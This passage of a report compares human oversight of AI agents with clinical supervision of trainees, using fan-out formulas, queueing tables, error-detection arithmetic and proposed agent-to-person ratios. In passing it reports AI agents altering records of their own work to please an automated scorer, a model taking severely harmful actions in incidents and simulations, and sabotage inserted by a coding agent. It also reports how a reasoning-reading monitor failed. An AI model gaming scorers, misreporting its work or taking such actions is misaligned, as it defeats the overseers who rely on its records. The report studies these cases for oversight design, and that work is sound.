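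The figures show that one agent's failure can make others much more likely, which hospital studies give little reason to expect of trainees. They don't show how often agents fail together in normal work, because these agents were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started, and many had a task that a fault in the evaluation made impossible.

Shared mistakes are a reason for more oversight, and particularly for caution about adding more copies of a model just because the first few did well. The explanation for harm in the anaesthesia studies, that two patients need the same doctor at once, also applies to agents. It is more worrying for them because a change in shared data could confuse every agent, and all of them may then need the supervisor in the same minute. The size of the effect that Burns and colleagues measured does not apply to agents, because the emergencies in their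 study were mostly unrelated.

One advantage of overseeing copies of the same AI agent is that a supervisor who finds a mistake in one knows what to look for in the others. A supervisor can learn less about other trainees from one trainee's mistake.

### Speed and volume

A senior doctor can usually follow what a trainee did overnight, because one person can see only a limited number of patients. Agents can produce far more work. METR (2026) reports that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks, and Anthropic's test runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer who oversees one such agent may have more to review than a doctor who supervises several trainees.

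Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate actions and explanations faster than people can meaningfully review them. People who must approve one step after another then stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The position paper gathers earlier evidence and does not test how quickly attention declines, but its account fits the rise in approvals without comment that He and colleagues found.

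The volume of work agents produce is a reason to give each one more oversight, and to count the decisions a person has to check instead of the number of agents. The clinical evidence on workload still applies, but mainly to the supervisor. Someone who has to read an agent's work to find its mistakes is doing a demanding job directly, like the nurses and trainees who seem to make more errors when they have more patients. The weaker link between deaths and patients per intensivist is less reassuring here, because other people did most of the watching for the intensivist.

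Speed matters less when the work can wait. A patient's illness can get worse while the doctor is busy, but a developer can usually pause an agent that is writing code with only a delay. This lets people supervise agents less closely when their work is easy to undo. Being able to pause an agent doesn't help when it is deleting records or sending payments, unless the software stops it before it acts.

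### A supervisor who knows less than the worker

Senior doctors have usually done the trainee's job for years, but a person overseeing an agent may never have done its work, or may do it less well than the agent. A JAMA opinion article that Emanuel co-wrote argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing, and that keeping humans involved may make outcomes worse. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte of the American Medical Association replies that medicine is more than such tasks and that doctors must stay in the loop, though his association represents doctors, who have an interest in the answer.

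Some evidence supports the JAMA argument. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems at complex medical reasoning, although such tests cover only part of a doctor's work. The supervisors' edits in the g-AMIE trial also worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

This difference is a reason to review individual judgements less closely where the agent is demonstrably better than its supervisor, and to strengthen checks that do not depend on superior expertise, such as comparing predictions with what later happened. The FDA's paper seems to recognise the problem for patients. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), functions that patients use directly may need stricter controls because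 patients are less able to spot errors.

The studies that found better care under direct supervision depend on a supervisor who can correct the worker, so their results apply to AI agents only where the supervisor is still able to do so. Fewer supervisors may have that ability as agents take on more work. Mitchell and colleagues describe an "irony of automation", a phrase from 1983, in which operators get less practice at handling a system's failures the more the system does. With agents, the worry that trainees will never learn to decide alone applies instead to future supervisors, who may need to keep doing some of the work themselves.

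### No nurses or pharmacists in between

Nurses and pharmacists check an intern's orders, but many AI agents act directly on files, accounts or customers without a similar check. Adding more agents does not necessarily provide one. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems of several agents that each rarely invented facts when working alone. When the researchers linked the agents, the rate of invented facts approached 14% because later agents built on earlier agents' errors.

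This is a strong reason for more oversight of agents. Some of the most reassuring clinical results, the flat death rates in July and in the trials of interns' hours, may depend on other staff catching mistakes, so they do not show that an agent would do little harm without such staff. The clinical evidence does support independent checks on a worker. For agents, these could include automated tests, limits on what each agent can access, and a second model that does not see the first one's explanation.

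Hiding an agent's explanation from whoever checks its work can help them catch problems. When Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught its incidents, one that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A pharmacist can check a dose against the patient's weight without relying on the doctor's explanation for it.

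### Weaker personal stakes

A trainee who carelessly harms a patient may lose their career, and most would find the harm hard to live with. An AI agent has no licence or income to lose, so the consequences of its mistakes fall on people, often the supervisor. According to Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, US malpractice law holds doctors responsible both when they follow harmful AI advice and when they ignore helpful advice. Bressman and colleagues propose making developers liable as their systems gain autonomy, which would at least give the people who can fix a system a reason to do so.

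Personal stakes do not always protect patients, though. Trainees in Canadian hospitals hesitated to ask for help partly because they wanted to seem competent. An agent has no reputation to lose, so it might in principle ask for help more readily.

Automated scoring can create a similar problem. METR found that many agents in the July incident looked for ways to alter the records of their own work because they expected an automated scorer to read those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained such alterations, and the ones METR saw were all small.

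AI agents have less at stake than trainee doctors, which is a reason to supervise them more closely. The clinical finding that workers may hide problems from whoever judges them seems to apply to agents too, even if the cause is different. Developers should at least avoid lowering an agent's score for stopping to ask.

### Sudden replacement by a new version

Trainees change slowly, so their seniors can learn which tasks to trust each of them with. A company can replace every AI agent it uses in an afternoon, and what a supervisor learned about the old agents may no longer apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act rests on the tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release.

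Versions of an AI agent can differ a great deal. When Anthropic recreated part of its most serious incident as a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But Anthropic could not find a single cause for the earlier model's behaviour, so users have little basis for assuming the next version will be safer at their own task.

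Supervisors should watch an AI agent more closely for a while after its model is updated. The July effect, the worsening of patient outcomes when new trainees start, is small on average, but hospitals don't replace all their staff at once, whereas an update can change every agent at once. The practice of starting every newcomer under direct supervision still applies to AI agents. Supervisors should grant autonomy to one version of an AI system for one kind of task, and be ready to withdraw it after an update. Annual tests like those Bressman and colleagues propose would come too late for a model that changes every few months.

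### Where agents are easier to supervise

**Agents do not tire.** The findings on interns' long shifts do not apply to them, so an agent needs no closer watching at 4 a.m. than at noon. Very long tasks may still need more checks, since Reid and colleagues note that language models can lose track of what they are doing. The evidence on fatigue does apply to human supervisors, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating them.

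**AI agents' work leaves a detailed record.** Hospital researchers rely on what staff notice and write down, but Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for review by an AI system. The search found no other cases as serious as the original four. If the damage is reversible, good records allow lighter supervision during the work, because someone can examine it later. But the records are not perfect evidence. An earlier, narrower search by Anthropic missed one of the incidents, and METR found altered transcripts, which is why agents should not be able to edit their own records.

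**People can test agents repeatedly.** Researchers can give an agent the same task 100 times and change one detail each time, which no hospital can do with a trainee and a patient. Anthropic used this method to learn that the model that stopped would usually have continued. Researchers can also compare a new version with the old one before switching. Such testing supports lighter oversight of tasks that testers can reproduce well, and it makes staged autonomy more practical for agents than for trainees.

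But good results in a test may not carry over to real work. Anthropic's tests before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a milder example, an AI agent that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at a newspaper's headquarters. Bergman similarly wants each hospital to test a system on its own patients before relying on it.

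**Another AI system can review the work first.** Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest having cheap models sort the cases, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and people see only the serious cases that remain unresolved. This could greatly reduce the amount of human oversight needed, but false alarms limit the reduction. Suppose agents produce 10,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and the AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones. A person then has to check 575 results instead of 10,000, but only 80 of those are wrong, and the AI reviewer misses another 20 wrong results.

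The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy is the same in every case. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A reviewer built on the same model as the worker may miss the same errors, so a person still needs to check a random sample of the results the reviewer passed.

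## Calculating how many AI agents one person can oversee

No trial has measured how many agents one person can oversee, but a team can make a rough estimate from how long an agent can work alone, how long a check takes, how often several agents need help at once, and how many errors a check finds. Most of these values are unknown, so the calculations below use assumed values, which a team could replace with its own measurements.

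### Fan-out

Robotics researchers met the same problem when one person had to steer several robots. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called **fan-out**, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone + time each check takes) ÷ time each check takes

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 5 minutes. The fan-out is (20 + 5) ÷ 5 = 5. While the first agent works for 20 minutes, the supervisor has just enough time to check the other four.

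Doubling the time alone to 40 minutes raises the fan-out to 9, and so does halving the check to 2.5 minutes. But increasing the time alone can also lengthen the check. An agent that works alone for twice as long may produce twice as much to check, which leaves the fan-out at (40 + 10) ÷ 10 = 5. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that needs less attention but takes instructions only in formal logic. Writing the instructions takes so long that the operator ends up worse off.

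A person who checks 20 minutes of an agent's work in five minutes also has to skip most of it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced text at least six times as fast as an average adult reads. If an agent wrote continuously for 20 minutes, a person would need at least two hours to read all of it, and the fan-out would be barely above 1.

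Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004). Eight people competed for prizes, each using 18 robots to search a maze. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving at once when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one moving all the time.

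In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014) say these tests showed a plateau of about eight robots, beyond which adding more brought diminishing returns. That figure is uncertain because Olsen and Wood report averages from 0.9 to 9.1, depending on the robot and the maze, and mention a plateau of 4 to 12 robots only as a hypothetical example. Becker and colleagues also say that some tasks have no plateau.

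One person has since directed far more than eight robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a US military field experiment in November 2021 in which one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles. The operator gave orders to groups of vehicles, such as to scan an area from above, and software divided the work among them. The operator also had help from a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who watched for faults, and a field crew that launched and recovered the vehicles.

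A developer can likewise give one instruction to a lead agent that passes work to 50 others. This saves the developer time on giving instructions but not on checking results, because each of the 50 results may be wrong in a different way.

Developers who run several agents at once still run only a few. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 such developers, and eight usually ran three sessions at a time. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention, and 16 developers tried short tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents running at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed tasks 63% faster. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The dashboard seems to have reduced the time developers needed to find the right agent, but not the time they needed to judge its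 work.

### When several agents need help at once

Fan-out assumes that agents take turns. If they need help at random moments, some will have to wait.

Suppose each agent needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others (assumed). The fan-out is then 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. With n agents, the chance that two or more need help at the same moment is

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

| Agents | Average number needing help | Chance that two or more need it at once |
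| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 20 | 1 | 26% |
| 100 | 5 | 96% |

With 100 agents, five need help at any moment on average, so one person could not keep up even if the requests came in perfect order. With 20, the requests would fill all the supervisor's time, and agents would still often have to wait. An agent may also start helpers, which raises n without anyone deciding to. Reid and colleagues recommend a platform-wide limit on how many such helpers can run at once.

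The next table again uses agents that work alone for 20 minutes and then need a five-minute check. It treats both times as averages and assumes that the actual times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, as in simple queueing models.

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait for a check | Agents working at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 55% | 2 minutes | 2.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 3.2 |
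| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 3.9 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 35 minutes | 4.0 |

So at the fan-out of 5, only 3.2 agents are working on average, and going from eight agents to 12 adds almost nothing except waiting. The point where the curve flattens, at about eight agents, depends on the assumed times.

A wait matters mainly when the agent cannot safely pause. Real requests may bunch together, as demands on anaesthesiologists do early in the morning, which would make both tables too optimistic.

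Occasional long repairs make the waits worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks arrive at random. Suppose a task arrives every 40 minutes on average and takes a person exactly 30 minutes to do by hand. Suppose also that with AI, a person spends 10 minutes reviewing each result, but one result in ten contains an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes 150 minutes to repair. The average human time per task falls from 30 minutes to 25. Yet by their formula, the average wait before anyone starts on a task nearly doubles, from 45 minutes to 88, because other tasks wait behind the long repairs.

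Bartolucci and Vivo also use their model to show that a reviewer who wants to keep the queue short should respond by checking fewer results and spending less time on each. They did not observe this in practice, but it fits the rise in approvals without comment that He and colleagues found. The chance of catching an error therefore probably falls as the number of agents rises, although simple calculations treat it as fixed.

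### Errors that get through

A supervisor who keeps up with every request can still miss errors. The number that get through is

errors left = total errors × (1 − share of errors in the checked work × share that a check detects)

Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks, 100 of which contain a serious error, and a check detects 60% of the errors it covers (all assumed).

| What the person checks | Checks | Errors caught | Errors left |
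| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 10,000 | 60 | 40 |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | 6 | 94 |
| A tenth that holds half of the errors | 1,000 | 30 | 70 |

At five minutes each, all 10,000 checks would take 833 hours, and a tenth of them would take 83. Checking a well-chosen tenth catches five times as many errors as checking a random tenth, but it still misses 30 more errors than checking everything.

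The 60% detection rate may be too high. Dissanayake and colleagues measured a rate of 39% for silent defects, and at that rate checking everything would leave 61 errors. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to spot. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted malicious code even after an explicit warning.

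A person could instead spread the 83 hours over all 10,000 tasks, at 30 seconds each. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review finds fewer errors than the one before. If review follows a curve of that shape, catching 60% of errors after five minutes and eventually all of them, 30 seconds would catch about 9%. That is slightly better than checking a random tenth of the tasks for five minutes each, but far worse than checking a well-chosen tenth. In practice 30 seconds would probably catch fewer, since a reviewer needs some time to understand the task.

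The result therefore depends heavily on how well a person or software picks the work to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to a human detected about 15% more problems than blanket oversight did, at the same false-alarm rate. This gain is useful but much smaller than the fivefold gain in the table, which comes from comparing good selection with random selection.

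Agents' own warnings are a poor guide to what needs checking. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. If supervisors checked only flagged work, and 31% of the serious errors in the example were flagged, 81 of the 100 errors would get through.

If the supervisor checks every result, the fan-out is 5. If the supervisor checks one result in ten, each agent works for 200 minutes between checks and the fan-out rises to (200 + 5) ÷ 5 = 41. Either way, the supervisor makes 96 checks in an eight-hour day. In that time, five agents produce 96 results with about one serious error, and on average 0.4 errors get through. Forty-one agents produce 960 results with 9.6 serious errors, of which about nine get through if the checks are random and 6.7 if the checked tenth holds half of the errors. Ten times the output therefore comes with 17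 to 24 times as many undetected errors. How many agents one person can oversee depends on how many errors are acceptable.

### Faults that many agents share

These calculations treat each error as a separate event, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. A 1% error rate could mean 100 unrelated errors in every batch of 10,000 tasks, or it could mean 99 perfect batches and one in which every task is wrong. The average is the same, but in the second case a supervisor could see many perfect batches before the one that fails.

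Random sampling is very good at finding a shared fault that reviewers can see. Suppose the fault is in every task and a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing it in each check. The chance of missing it is then 0.4³, or 6%, after three checks and 1% after five. At the same detection rate, a visible fault that affects only one task in 100 takes about 500 random checks to find with 95% probability. Once someone finds the fault, a single correction may fix every copy.

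If reviewers cannot see the fault, their chance of noticing it is zero in every check, so all 10,000 tasks pass. More checks of the same kind don't help, and neither does giving each person fewer agents to oversee.

The same problem limits what a second reviewer can add. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, only 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4). But a 60% detection rate could also mean that every reviewer catches the same 60% of errors and misses the rest. A second reviewer then finds nothing new, and the team needs a different kind of check to find the remaining 40%.

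### What clinical studies can supply

Clinical studies offer methods for estimating several of these inputs, but few numbers that apply to agents.

| Input | What clinical studies offer | What has to come from agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time alone and time per check | No figure that applies | Timings from real use |
| How often needs coincide | A method: counting overlapping demands minute by minute | The counts |
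| Share of errors that reach the supervisor | Evidence that fixed rules on when to call can raise it | The share for each kind of task |
| Share of errors a check detects | Evidence that supervisors change many plans | Tests with planted errors |
| Faults shared by copies | Almost nothing | Repeated runs of the same model |

Timings should come from real use because people do not leave a worker alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood first measured how long their robots could run unattended, but these times were consistently longer than those in actual use, because operators stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot.

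The most useful clinical result here comes from the Harvard rules on when to call a supervisor. Trainees reported 98% of critical events with the rules, compared with 67% without them. If a similar list raised the share of agents' serious errors that reach a supervisor from 67% to 98%, and checks still detected 60% of the errors that reached one, undetected errors would fall from 60 to 41 per 100. Nobody has shown that a list would have this effect with agents. An agent may have no sign that it has made a serious error, whereas a trainee can recognise a major wound complication.

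### Extending the anaesthesia result from four to fifty

The anaesthesia study by Burns and colleagues comes closest to measuring an oversight ratio, but extending its trend to larger numbers gives very different results depending on the curve used. The study's three groups had adjusted rates of death or major complications of 5.06%, 5.25% and 5.75%. If these groups represent 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 operations per anaesthesiologist, a straight line through the points predicts a rate of about 22% at 50 operations. A curve that multiplies the odds by the same factor for each additional operation predicts about 58%. A quadratic curve, which bends upwards, predicts 371%, which is impossible.

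All three curves pass within about 0.2 percentage points of the observed rates, so we cannot choose between them from the data. A curve that levelled off at 6% would also be hard to rule out.

The supervisor's job would also change long before the number of operations reached 50. Epstein and Dexter found that anaesthetising a first patient takes 22 minutes on average. At that rate, four patients take about an hour and a half, and 50 would take more than 18 hours. An anaesthesiologist with 50 operations could not be present for the critical parts, so the study's results would no longer apply, because they come from doctors who were present. Even a perfect curve for anaesthesia would not describe 50 copies of one AI model, because the copies can all fail together.

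### Ratios proposed for AI agents

Several companies have nevertheless proposed numbers. Microsoft introduced the term "human-agent ratio" in April 2025. According to Shah (2026), in *Human-Agent Ratio*, a guide from the coding-agent company Augment Code, Microsoft gave no figure because the right ratio depends on the task. Shah suggests a formula for software teams:

agents = (weekly hours set aside for oversight − hours spent reviewing people's code) ÷ weekly oversight hours per agent

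In one example, a team of eight engineers sets aside 80 hours a week for review and spends 40 of them on each other's code, which leaves 40 for agents. Each agent needs 12 hours of oversight a week: ten to review its eight changes, at 1.25 hours each, and two for permissions, records and approvals. The team can therefore oversee 40 ÷ 12 ≈ 3 agents. In another example, six engineers who maintain shared software can oversee 14 agents, because each change is small and takes 15 minutes to review. The inputs are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. If each review in the first example took 2.5 hours, the team could oversee only one agent.

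Other proposals are much higher. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote in 2025 that two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 specialised agents that run a whole process, such as taking on a new customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, hopes the company will have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents in ten years.

The last column of the table shows how much time each agent would get in an eight-hour day. For Shah's teams, it comes from the formula, with a five-day week. For the others, it is based on the person spending the whole day supervising.

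| Source | Agents per person | What the number rests on | Supervisor's time per agent per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah, product team | 0.4 | Formula with illustrative inputs | 144 minutes |
| Shah, maintenance team | 2.3 | Formula with illustrative inputs | 84 minutes |
| Long and colleagues | 3 | What most of 14 experienced developers usually ran | 160 minutes |
| Superset | 5 to 7 | The company's account of its own staff | 69 to 96 minutes |
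| McKinsey | 10 to 50 | The firm's "experience" | 10 to 48 minutes |
| Huang, in Fortune | 100 | A hope for 2036 | 5 minutes |

None of these numbers comes from counting the errors that got past the supervisor. Most come from companies that sell agents, the tools or chips for running them, or advice on using them. The highest figures may be right, but with five or ten minutes a day per agent, a person can check only a small sample of each agent's work. Such a ratio is safe only if the agents rarely make serious errors, other checks catch most of the ones they make, or mistakes are easy to undo. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, says that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds, where the problem becomes deciding which agents deserve attention.

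A simulation from October 2026 suggests that no single ratio of agents to people would suit every team. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, searched for the cheapest mix of developers and agents in 432 scenarios, counting wages, the agents' running costs and the cost of bugs that reached users. In the model, developers had to spend time supervising most types of agent. The best mix depended on many factors, including how capable the agents were and how fast the project had to move. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than all-human teams, but less capable agents had no consistent advantage. These results depend on assumptions about how often agents make mistakes and how much supervision they need, and nobody has yet measured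 either well.
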